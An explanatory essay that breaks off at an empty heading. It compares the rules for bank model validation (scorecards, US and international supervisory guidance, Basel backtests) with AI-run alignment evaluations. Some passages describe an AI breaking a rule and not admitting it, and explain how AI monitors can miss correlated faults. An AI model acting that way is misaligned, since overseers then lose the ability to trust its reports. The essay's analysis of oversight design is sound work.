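# When financial regulators accepted automated checks in place of human sign-off, and what that implies for AI-run alignment evaluations

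## What model validation is and what it means to replace a human sign-off

Model validation means checking whether a quantitative model works as intended, where it fails and what a firm may use it for. A model here is a method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the loss a bank would suffer in a recession, and people base decisions on those estimates. A bad model can lead a bank to make many risky loans before any borrower misses a payment, so bank supervisors in the United States and Britain have long told banks to have someone other than the model's builders examine it.

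The examination normally leads to a sign-off, the recorded decision of an accountable person that a model, loan, trade or communication may go ahead. Computers now do much of the examining in finance, but whether they have also taken over the sign-off is a separate question. The two are easy to confuse because a firm can describe either one as "automating the check". The difference also matters for AI developers, who test whether their systems stay within intended limits and can choose to hand part of that testing to other AI systems. Financial regulators have faced a similar choice for decades.

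### A scorecard from sample to monitoring

A credit scorecard is a model that gives a loan applicant points for facts such as past payment record, and adds them up. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, set out an artificial one small enough to work by hand. It uses a single fact, the share of the available credit limit that the applicant has already drawn, and sorts applicants into three groups with breaks at 0.3 and 0.8. Each group has a weight $w$: the logarithm of the share of good payers who fall in the group divided by the share of bad payers who do. The weight of the top group is −0.4, which means that heavy users of credit are about two-thirds as common among good payers as among bad ones. The card then computes a probability of default $PD$ and a score $S$:

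$$z = -2.0 - 0.8w, \qquad PD = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad S = 600 + \frac{20}{\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{1-PD}{50\,PD}$$

The last formula only changes the scale. A score of 600 means odds of 50 to 1 that the borrower will pay, and every 20 points doubles the odds. An applicant who has drawn 90% of the limit has a default probability of 15.7% and a score of 536. The lender declines the application because the score is below the cut-off of 550, which is equivalent to a default probability of about 10%.

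In a real card, the weights come from past borrowers. The development sample normally includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The modeller has to guess how the rejected applicants would have behaved, because nobody lent to them. These sample sizes come from *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, wrote for its examiners in 2007.

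The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes a model that Fed economists built from the credit records of 200,437 people to study how scoring affects access to credit. They counted a person as bad if any account went 90 days overdue, or ended in something worse such as bankruptcy or repossession, within 18 months; 28% of the sample did. They started with 312 characteristics and kept 19. To make the process transparent, they selected the characteristics by fixed rules, whereas commercial developers also draw on experience. The economists still had to choose the 90 days, the 18 months and the threshold for deciding whether another characteristic was worth adding. They described that threshold as somewhat arbitrary. A validator has to examine choices like these as well as the arithmetic.

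In the next step, validation, someone independent of the design examines the reasoning behind the card, tries it on borrowers the modeller held back from the sample, and checks that the version running on the bank's computers matches the one on paper. Ahmadi Achachlouei's tests check this match with 40 inputs, many of them at or near the breaks between groups. One of the faults he planted gives the top group a weight of +0.7 instead of −0.4. The applicant at 90% then scores 561 and gets the loan, and the tests catch the error. Another fault puts an applicant at exactly 0.8 in the middle group, which raises the score by 11.5 points and lowers the estimated default probability by 4.6 percentage points. Both versions still decline this applicant, so comparing only the decisions would not reveal the fault.

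The original tests missed a third fault. The developer claimed in a note that predicted and actual defaults matched acceptably, but one segment of borrowers had 45 defaults when 20 were expected. The tests caught this only after the author added a comparison for each segment. Once someone has thought to add such a comparison, software can run it every night.

After validation, someone must decide whether the bank may use the card, for which products and applicants, and with what cut-off. The cut-off is a business decision because a lower one brings in more customers and more losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under this guidance, a bank was to keep a seriously deficient model out of use or under very tight limits, and to reject it if nobody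 could repair it.

Once the card is in use, it can become less accurate over time, so staff monitor whether late payment still rises as scores fall and whether the odds attached to each score still hold. The FDIC gives the example of a score at which one customer in 20 was expected to turn out bad, but five in 20 did. Staff also count overrides, the cases in which a loan officer goes against the score. Frequent overrides, or overrides that repeatedly prove more accurate than the card, suggest that the card needs rebuilding.

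### Who does the checking

Banks commonly divide this work among three "lines of defence", which the OCC describes in *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners. The first line is the business that takes the risk. For a scorecard, that means the lending department and the modellers who build for it. The second line is independent risk staff, who validate the model and challenge the developers' own tests. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the validators were competent and independent and did the work on time, but does not repeat the validation.

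Validating a model is separate from approving it. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2024) describes validators' main task as giving an objective opinion on whether a model is sound for a particular use, and wants them to have no stake in whether the bank approves the model. The 2011 American guidance gave a model's owner, normally in the business unit, "ultimate accountability" for its use and performance, and gave risk-control staff the authority to restrict its use. If developers and validators could not agree, the OCC's handbook suggested that a management committee vote, with the manager in charge of both groups usually abstaining.

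On 17 April 2026, the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew both American documents and replaced them with shorter guidance. The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes.

### Test, judgement and signature

In the earlier example of the card that misplaces an applicant at exactly 0.8, the *test* is running the inputs through both versions and recording that one score differs by 11.5 points, which doesn't require a person.

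The *judgement* is whether the difference matters. It may be harmless if a bank uses the card only to accept or reject applicants, since no applicant gets a different answer. But lenders also use scores to set interest rates and estimate losses, and using this card for those purposes would understate the risk of these borrowers. Somebody must also judge whether those 40 inputs were the right ones to try. The FDIC warned its examiners that validation takes "considerable subjective business judgment" as well as technical skill.

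With the *signature*, a particular person accepts the card, perhaps with conditions, and becomes answerable for it. Experiments can show whether a computer tests or judges as well as a person does, but they can't show that it is answerable, because that depends on whom a supervisor can question, fine or remove.

So a bank could automate all of its tests and some of its judgements and still require a human to sign off. Ahmadi Achachlouei's proposed design works this way. Fixed software runs the mandatory tests, and an AI agent may draft findings and propose further tests but has no authority to waive a test or approve a model. This could fairly be called "automated validation", but it does not replace human sign-off.

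### Assist, filter, decide

Delegation to a machine comes in degrees. The machine can *assist* by supplying results to a person who looks at every case, *filter* by passing only flagged cases to a person, or *decide* by settling the matter itself. It also matters a great deal whether the check covers a single case, such as one loan or one trade, or a whole model that will go on to handle thousands of cases.

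| | Assist | Filter | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A single case** | A loan officer reads the score alongside the application | Applications in a middle band of scores go to a loan officer | The cut-off alone settles who gets a credit card |
| **A whole model** | Software runs the tests; people judge the results and approve the model | Partial: people examine some minor models closely only if monitoring gives cause | No example yet |

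The claim that machines have replaced human sign-off depends on two cells in the lower row, "filter" and the one beside it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which took effect in April 2026, lets a bank limit its work on immaterial models to listing them, monitoring their performance and watching for conditions that would make them material. If software did the monitoring and called a person only when performance slipped, that would be filtering. However, the guidance does not mention software in this role, and the bank judges which models are immaterial, so the guidance at most partly fills the "filter" cell. The cell beside it is empty. Filling it would require a regulator that accepted a machine's approval of a whole model with no person deciding.

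The Federal Reserve's 2007 report defines credit scoring as a statistical technology for quantifying a borrower's credit risk. Credit scoring occupies the whole upper row and has gone furthest towards letting a machine decide. Even where the loan officer has dropped out, people still choose the cut-off, validate the scorecard and answer for it, so the human sign-off has moved from the loan to the model. The FDIC regarded an unvalidated scorecard as more dangerous where a bank lent on the score alone. On that view, the more authority a model has over individual cases, the more human checking the model itself needs.

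Trade surveillance is the search of market records for manipulation, insider trading and similar abuses. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, does much of this work in the United States. FINRA's *Technology* describes hundreds of surveillance algorithms running over the data. Its *Key Statistics* reports an average of 716 billion market events a day in a single year, and 1,369 referrals of suspected abuse to other regulators and law enforcement that year. The software filters the data for patterns, and people decide what to do about them.

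An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system pursues the aims and keeps to the limits its developers intend. An evaluator might give the system a task that is much easier to finish by breaking a rule, then record whether it breaks the rule and whether it admits doing so. Increasingly, the evaluator may itself be an AI system, or auditing agent, that plans and runs the test. Such an evaluation belongs in the lower row of the grid because it tests a whole system that will act in many situations. The long experience with credit cut-offs and trade alerts comes from the upper row and does not automatically apply to alignment evaluations.

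### False alarms and misses

A check can flag something harmless, which is a false alarm, or pass something faulty, which is a miss. Suppose a surveillance program examines 10,020 trades, of which 20 are manipulative. It flags 15 of those 20, and it also flags 100 of the 10,000 honest trades. Its miss rate is 5 in 20, or 25%, and its false-alarm rate is 1%. Yet 100 of the 115 alerts, or 87%, are false alarms, because honest trades far outnumber manipulative ones.

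The analyst at least knows about the false alarms. If the program only assisted, a person would look at all 10,020 trades and might spot the five it missed. When the program filters, nobody looks at those five, and nothing in the alerts shows that they exist. If the program decided, for instance by blocking trades, it would turn away 100 honest traders because of its false alarms.

Lenders have the opposite blind spot, because they can't observe whether the applicants they declined would have repaid. If a scorecard accepts a bad borrower, the bank finds out when the borrower eventually stops paying. But it gets no such evidence about a good borrower it turned away, so modellers have to guess how rejected applicants would have behaved. The FDIC's manual notes that lending to these applicants merely to improve the model would cost too much.

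When events do not reveal what a checker missed, a tester can plant faults and count how many the checker finds. By Ahmadi Achachlouei's calculation, a checker with no failures in 12 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. To show with the same confidence that an auditing agent misses no more than 1% of misconduct, an evaluator of AI systems would need to plant 299 independent examples of misconduct, and the agent would have to catch them all.

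For each task that regulators have let a machine take over, we need to know what evidence they had beforehand and who remained responsible afterward. A low miss rate would be one good reason to delegate. Volume is another, but it is less reassuring, because no staff could read 716 billion market events a day no matter how many abuses the software misses.

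## What bank supervisors' guidance says about who must validate a model

Bank supervisors' guidance covers who should examine a model and what authority that person needs, so any decision to let software replace human sign-off should appear there. Supervisors in the United States, Britain, Canada, the euro area, Singapore and Hong Kong have all issued such guidance, and none of them lets a machine approve a model. But the American agencies have loosened many of the requirements around approval, including how often a bank must review a model and where validators belong in the organisation. They have also excluded generative AI from the guidance. Together these changes give banks more room to use machines in validation than the older guidance did.

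### The American guidance of 2011 and 2026

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the guidance that bankers usually call SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it after 15 years, and the OCC and the FDIC issued the same text. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. On the day it was issued, the OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

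| | 2011 (SR 11-7) | 2026 (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective challenge** | By "objective, informed parties" | By "individuals" with expertise, independence and standing |
| **Independence** | Generally, validators neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Validators need enough independence to stay objective; the bank's organisational structure does not settle the quality of their work |
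| **Frequency** | A review of every model at least once a year | No fixed interval |
| **Materiality** | Rigour in proportion to a model's importance and complexity | The same, but immaterial models may need only listing and monitoring |
| **Vendor models** | The same principles apply, and the vendor should supply evidence of design and testing | The same principles apply, even if the vendor withholds code, data or method |
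| **Generative AI** | No mention | Out of scope |

The 2011 guidance called for an annual review short of full validation, in which a bank had to establish whether the model was working as intended and whether the earlier validation was still sufficient. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The 2026 guidance sets no interval, and timing depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and what data the bank has. Validation still normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use a model first and validate it later if it considers safeguards such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

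With a yearly review, a person looks at every model whether or not anything seems wrong. Dropping that schedule and basing the timing on changes in a model or its performance could let monitoring software determine which models a person examines and when, even among material models.

Under the 2026 guidance, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. A model that helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that does neither. By that reasoning, a bank would struggle to argue that a tool for validating its main lending models is immaterial, even if the tool was cheap.

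The guidance on vendor models also matters, because many banks would probably buy an AI validator instead of building one. In 2011 the agencies wanted banks to obtain the vendor's test results, keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and plan for losing access to the product. If a bank hired outsiders to validate a model, someone inside the bank had to be able to understand and evaluate their work. The 2026 guidance covers this more briefly. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may not hand over the code, but still describes sound practice as understanding the product's design, development data and performance, and checking its results against actual outcomes. A bank that relies on outside help should oversee it properly. A bank that bought a validator built on another company's language model could check its results, but would have difficulty understanding its design and development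 data.

### Individuals, rigour and structure

Two sentences in the 2026 guidance bear directly on machine validators. The agencies write that effective challenge is "performed by individuals". They also write that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review", not on how the bank organises its risk management function.

A bank that wanted a machine validator could cite the sentence about rigour and argue that, if the rigour of the review is what counts, it should not matter who or what carries it out. Much of validation is calculation. The agencies list outlier analysis and backtests, which compare past predictions with outcomes. For some models, they accept that comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, they recommend using its results to evaluate that judgement. An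 AI agent that ran more of these tests than a human team could, on every model every night, would be more rigorous in at least one ordinary sense.

But the argument takes the sentence out of context. The agencies contrast rigour with organisational structure, such as whether validators and modellers report to different executives. The sentence means a bank need not arrange its departments in a particular way, and it has no bearing on whether the validators are human. The agencies' next sentence is about the technical knowledge that makes "meaningful critique, and sound judgment" possible. Before 2026, SR 11-7 already told banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes, since separate reporting lines were only one way to support it, and the same passage described validators as people.

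The word "individuals" is better evidence that validators must be human than the 2011 word "parties", which could include a department or an outside firm. "Individuals" ordinarily means human beings, but the word is not conclusive. The drafters probably did not choose it to exclude machines, because they had already put the AI systems most likely to act as validators outside the guidance.

The requirement of standing is harder for a machine to meet. A validator needs enough influence "to effect any change", which in practice means being able to tell the head of lending to stop using a profitable model. A bank could give software some of this power by setting its systems to block any scorecard that fails a mandatory test, unless the head of lending persuades somebody to change the settings. Passing the tests is not enough to justify approval, however, because a model that passes them all may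 still be wrong for its purpose or have a fault that nobody thought to test for, as Ahmadi Achachlouei's artificial scorecard did. The 2026 guidance is compatible with letting software block a model, but offers no support for letting it approve one.

The agencies mention approval only once, in a passage about handling problems "before and after a model is approved for use", and they do not say who approves it. But they expect a bank to identify the "individual(s) responsible" for validation and the other main activities in a model's life. So even a bank that gave an AI agent all the validation work would need to name a person responsible for it.

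The agencies state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. A bank that let an AI agent approve its models would therefore not get into trouble for ignoring the word "individuals". It could still get into trouble for the consequences, since the agencies keep the power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. A bank could try machine approval at its own risk, but that doesn't mean any supervisor has examined the practice and accepted it.

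### Generative and agentic AI

An agentic AI system can plan and carry out a multi-step task with little supervision. The agencies excluded both generative and agentic AI from the 2026 guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". In a footnote, they add that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

A script that compares two copies of a scorecard, like the one in the earlier example, isn't a model under the agencies' definition, because it follows fixed rules and has no statistical theory behind it. It therefore needs no validation as one. A program that learns from past data how a scorecard normally performs, and estimates how far it has drifted, would probably count as a model, and the bank should validate it in proportion to its importance. An AI agent that reads the developer's documents, decides which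 tests to run and drafts the findings is outside the guidance, even though it exercises far more judgement than the program that estimates drift.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argued that banks still have to face the risks of these systems. The footnote supports that view, since it leaves the question to the banks without excusing them from it. By June 2026 regulators were also raising AI use in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella organisation published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

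In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The OCC's description does not mention AI as a validator, so the request may not settle whether AI can serve as one. In September the agencies published the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), which concerns banks' outside suppliers.

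The nearest thing to American guidance on these systems is a framework for bank examiners, which the OCC announced on 4 November in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that the law previously called artificial intelligence, including the ordinary systems that banks already use. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI, since the April guidance covers the rest.

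Its central idea is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase, with tighter limits on what the system can do by itself, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. The sophistication of the technology matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Although the OCC does not draw the comparison itself, the same reasoning would separate an AI agent that drafts a validation report from one that approves the model. A person has a chance to catch a mistake in the draft, but a mistaken approval may let a faulty model make thousands of loans.

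The framework also distinguishes two forms of human control, defined in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before anyone acts on it. With a human "on the loop", the system acts while a person monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The choice may depend on factors such as the consequences of the action, whether the bank can reverse it, and the volume of work. Human-on-the-loop control could in principle cover a machine that approved models while a person monitored it. However, the OCC also suggests that a bank name accountable executives and give someone the authority to approve a system at important stages of its life.

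Like the April guidance, the framework imposes no requirements. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and stated in a footnote that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human".

### Supervisors outside the United States

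Other supervisors have put more emphasis on individual responsibility. In Britain, the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, which supervisors require banks to have to absorb losses. The PRA expects these banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk management. British law makes such managers personally accountable, and regulators can fine or ban them. Validators must provide independent challenge, and whoever approves the model, whether one person or a committee, has to make sure that the bank acts on the validators' recommendations, which limits software to preparing material for the decision.

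When euro-area banks use internal models to calculate capital requirements, they are bound by the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. It requires the bank's management body, or a committee of it, and senior management to approve all material aspects of the methods for rating borrowers and estimating losses. If a statistical model assigns the ratings, the bank must add human judgement and oversight. The largest banks also need permission from the European Central Bank (ECB) before they use such a model. The ECB's guide to internal models, revised in July 2025 to cover machine learning, also addresses how far validators must be separate from developers within the organisation. European supervisors are stricter on this than the American agencies, which no longer treat organisational structure as decisive.

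Canada's guidance differs in scope. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027, and the guideline counts AI and machine-learning methods as models. A Canadian bank that used an AI agent as a validator would therefore probably have to treat the agent as a model too, with a risk rating, an owner and a review of its own. If a second AI agent did that review, it would probably need a review as well, and the bank would eventually need a person to do one.

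In a December 2024 information paper on AI model risk management, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) described what banks were already doing. Some required independent validation for higher-risk AI and allowed review by colleagues for lower-risk AI. This resembles the American approach to materiality, with less independence where less is at stake, but people still carried out the lighter check in Singapore.

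The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has shown the most direct interest in using AI to check AI. In August 2024 it told banks to keep a human in control of decisions in the early stages of using generative AI with customers. In 2025 it encouraged banks in its "sandbox", a supervised programme for trying out new technology, to explore "AI versus AI", including tools that check the quality of other systems' output. But a tool that checks a chatbot's answers works on single cases, so it would belong in the upper row of the earlier grid, with credit cut-offs and trade alerts. Approval of the chatbot itself would remain a separate decision.

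### Using AI to monitor AI

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, took up the same idea in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation report of 10 June 2026. The report proposed 12 practices for banks and other financial firms. The tenth is human oversight that suits the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI, so a firm would supervise an agent that moves money more closely than a program that summarises documents.

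According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB's draft recommendations on oversight reflected the limits of human review at scale and directed banks towards having AI systems monitor other AI systems. As with trade surveillance, a volume too large for human review is not evidence that an AI monitor would catch the harmful actions. The FSB also pointed out that refusing to adopt AI has risks, such as leaving a firm less able to detect fraud. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, welcomed that point and asked the FSB not to let its practices and case studies turn into detailed rules (GFMA, 2026).

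The FSB lists more than 100 organisations and individuals that responded. Some worried about shared failure, in which the checker makes the same error as the thing it checks because the two have something in common. Certavixx Technologies, which was promoting its own approach to assurance, agreed that continuous human monitoring becomes impractical at scale. But it warned that an AI monitor that shares models, data or other dependencies with the system it evaluates would quietly remove effective challenge. It also warned of an earlier danger, that human overseers may remain in place on paper but habitually approve whatever the machine recommends.

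Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose an AI validator misses 10% of faults, and the bank adds an AI monitor that also misses 10%. The share of faults that get past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{validator misses}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{validator misses})$$

Suppose an automated validator and an automated monitor each miss 10% of the faults in a bank's model. If they make their mistakes independently, 1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If they use the same underlying language model and the monitor misses half of the faults that the validator missed, 5% (0.1 × 0.5) get through. If the monitor misses all of those faults, 10% get through and the monitor has added nothing. To tell these cases apart, the bank would need to plant faults and see which ones each system misses. Counting how often the two systems agree isn't enough, because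 they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong.

MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* extended the worry from one bank to the whole financial system. The FSB had warned that firms trading with the same AI models may all buy or sell at once and make a crisis worse. MSP Advisory argued that firms also rely on the same models for control, and that the draft had left this out. If many banks validate their models with the same AI product, they will all miss the errors that product misses. Human validators can miss errors too, but different banks employ different people, which gives some protection.

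In their guidance, the American agencies ask banks to consider risk across all their models together, including reliance on "common assumptions, data, or methodologies" that could make several models fail at once. A bank could apply the same reasoning to the tools it uses for validation, since nothing in it is specific to lending models. The agencies do not apply it to those tools themselves, and a single bank could not do much about a product that its competitors also use.

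The FSB's final report, released in October 2026, again contains 12 practices (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). Under the FSB's charter, its decisions are not binding. A euro-area bank that followed the FSB's advice and built an AI monitor for its capital models would still need its own management and the ECB to approve those models.

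## How backtests came to decide the standing of a bank's risk model

A supervisor's permission to use a capital model is not permanent. Since the 1990s, supervisors have checked models of trading risk with backtests, which compare a model's predictions with actual results. A bad enough result can raise a bank's capital requirement or end its permission to use the model, before anyone has worked out what went wrong. This is a rare case in which a calculation can count against a whole model, though a good result is not enough to get a model approved.

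### Value at risk and banks' own models

*Value at risk* is an estimate of how much a bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies could lose when prices move. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $10 million at 99% confidence, its model predicts a loss of more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. One simple way to calculate the figure is to work out what the bank's current positions would have gained or lost on each of the past 500 days, and find the loss that only the five worst days exceeded. The figure doesn't measure how large the losses on the worst days are, so the loss on that one day in 100 could be $11 million or $500 million.

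In April 1993 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors from many countries agree on international standards, proposed a standard method for setting capital against such losses. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and in April 1995 the Committee proposed letting them, with safeguards. This gave banks an incentive to understate their risk, because a lower estimate meant a smaller capital requirement.

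The Basel Committee's main answer to that temptation was a backtest, which it described in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Many banks already compared each day's value at risk with the profit or loss that followed. The Committee required banks that used their own models to make this comparison, and penalized poor results.

### The traffic-light test

The test counts *exceptions*, the days on which a bank loses more than its value at risk. Each quarter, the bank counts the exceptions over the latest 12 months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate 99% model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. The capital requirement used a ten-day value at risk, but the test uses a one-day figure because a large trading bank changes its positions so much in ten days that comparing its losses with the ten-day figure would mean little.

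In 1996 the capital requirement was roughly the ten-day value at risk multiplied by three, and the multiplier rose with the number of exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current standard, keeps the same zones but calls the yellow one amber. Its multiplier starts at 1.50 and applies to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, instead of value at risk.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier now |
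|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Under the 1996 rules, a bank with a ten-day value at risk of $100 million needed $300 million of capital with four exceptions, $340 million with five and $400 million with ten. The penalties are almost the same in proportion today, with five exceptions adding 13% and ten adding a third.

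Each step in the multiplier is meant to raise an understated risk estimate to the 99% level. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that a model covers 98% of outcomes instead of 99%. If gains and losses follow a normal distribution, the 98% level lies 2.05 standard deviations from the average and the 99% level lies 2.33, which is about 1.14 times as far. Raising the multiplier from 3 to about 3.4 therefore corrects the estimate. The same calculation gives 3.65 for seven exceptions, 3.99 for ten and about 4.5 for 15, but the scale stops at 4. The Committee also warned that larger increases might be necessary if real trading losses have "fat tails", meaning that extreme losses are more common than the normal distribution implies.

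### How often the test is wrong

Even an accurate model has unlucky years. If every day has the same probability $p$ of an exception, and one day's result does not affect another's, the probability of exactly $k$ exceptions in 250 days follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{250}{k}\,p^{k}\,(1-p)^{250-k}$$

For an accurate 99% model, $p$ is 0.01. The probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. So an accurate model leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the same probabilities for less accurate models, from which the chance of landing in each zone follows:

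| True coverage of the model | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If leaving the green zone counts as an alarm, the false-alarm rate is 10.8%. The miss rate is 43.9% for a model with 98% coverage, which has twice as many bad days as it should, and 12.8% for a model with 97% coverage, which has three times as many. These faults matter financially because, with a normal distribution, value at risk has to be nearly 25% larger to cover 99% of outcomes than to cover 97%.

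A regulator that supervised 100 banks with accurate models would therefore see about 11 of them leave the green zone in a typical year through bad luck. It could avoid most of these false alarms by starting the yellow zone at seven exceptions, which only 1.4% of accurate models would reach. But then 76.4% of models with 98% coverage would pass, along with 37.5% of those with 97%. No cut-off makes both errors small, so the Committee rejected a single pass mark and created a middle zone where the supervisor would look further.

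Ten exceptions are much stronger evidence, because an accurate model has that many in about one year in 4,000. A regulator that punishes every bank in the red zone will therefore rarely punish a good model, but in any one year it will miss more than three-quarters of the models with 97% coverage.

### What is automatic and what supervisors decide

In 1996 the Committee gave supervisors the most discretion in the yellow zone, where the statistics were least clear. Supervisors would normally raise the bank's multiplier, but the bank could avoid the increase by proving that its model was sound. The decision depended largely on what had caused the exceptions. The increase should apply if an overseas office had reported its positions incorrectly, because the model was not capturing the bank's real risks. It might not be appropriate if markets had suddenly become far more volatile, since nearly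 every model might have failed.

In the red zone, the supervisor was supposed to raise the multiplier from three to four automatically and start investigating. Even here the Committee allowed for rare cases in which one violent change in markets caused many exceptions at once. But it then committed itself to "an automatic and non-discretionary increase", so it evidently expected supervisors to use this allowance very seldom.

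The current standard leaves less discretion in the middle zone, where the supervisor "will impose" a higher requirement. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or may disallow the model. For a bank-wide model, the penalty can therefore follow automatically from the backtest result, but a person decides whether to withdraw the model.

The rules are harsher for a single trading desk, a group of traders with a common strategy and set of limits. If in 12 months a desk has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, the bank must stop using its model to calculate that desk's capital requirement and switch to the regulators' standardised calculation, which usually gives a higher figure.

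That limit of 12 exceptions is very lenient. By the binomial formula, an accurate model would exceed it in about one year in 500,000. A model with 95% coverage, which has five times as many exceptions as it should, would stay within it in 51.8% of years. The Committee does not justify the limit in these terms, but under it a desk almost never loses an accurate model by chance, and many poor models pass.

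### The profit-and-loss attribution test

A model can pass a backtest because it is good, or because nothing happened in the part of the market it leaves out. For example, if a model omits the gap between two related interest rates, the omission will not cause any exceptions in a year when the gap barely moves.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Committee overhauled its rules for trading risk in the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which added a profit-and-loss attribution test to look for such omissions. Every day, the bank takes the positions each desk held at the end of the previous day and calculates the profit or loss on them in two ways. One calculation uses the pricing models behind the bank's reported profits, and the other uses the risk model's own, often simpler, valuations. A large difference suggests that the risk model is leaving something out.

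The test compares the two series over 250 days with two statistics. For the Spearman correlation, the bank ranks the days in each series from the largest loss to the largest gain and measures how closely the ranks agree:

$$r_S = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(R_H, R_T)}{\sigma_{R_H}\,\sigma_{R_T}}$$

Here $R_H$ are the ranks from the pricing models, $R_T$ are the ranks from the risk model, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each set of ranks. The other statistic, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two series, each of which gives the share of days with a profit or loss at or below a given amount.

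The test needs both statistics because each can miss a serious fault. If the risk model always showed half the true gain or loss, it would still rank the days correctly, giving a correlation of 1, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would be about 0.16 for normally distributed results. If the model instead produced the right set of gains and losses but assigned them to the wrong days, the distance would be zero, and only the low correlation would reveal the fault.

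A desk is in the green zone if its correlation is above 0.80 and its distance is below 0.09. It is in the red zone, and loses its model, if its correlation is below 0.70 or its distance is above 0.12. Any other desk is in the amber zone and keeps its model but pays a capital surcharge. The original version had no amber zone. The Risk.net article *Basel to scrap automatic fails for P&L test* reported that the Committee proposed it after banks argued that the test was too hard to pass.

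This test has a weaker statistical basis than the backtest. The Committee attaches a p-value of 0.055 to the red threshold for distance, but that figure does not give the test's real false-alarm rate, meaning how often a gap this large would occur by chance. It matches the standard formula for two independent samples, and two valuations of the same positions are not independent.

A good model could fail on a well-hedged desk, for example. Gains and losses there nearly cancel out, so the daily totals are small, and slight differences in timing or data between the two systems can outweigh them.

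The test can also miss errors, because it compares two of the bank's own calculations, and these will agree if both use the same wrong price. Banks are even allowed to align some of the risk model's data with the data behind the pricing models, though they must justify this to the supervisor and show how much it changes the result.

### Where the attribution test stands now

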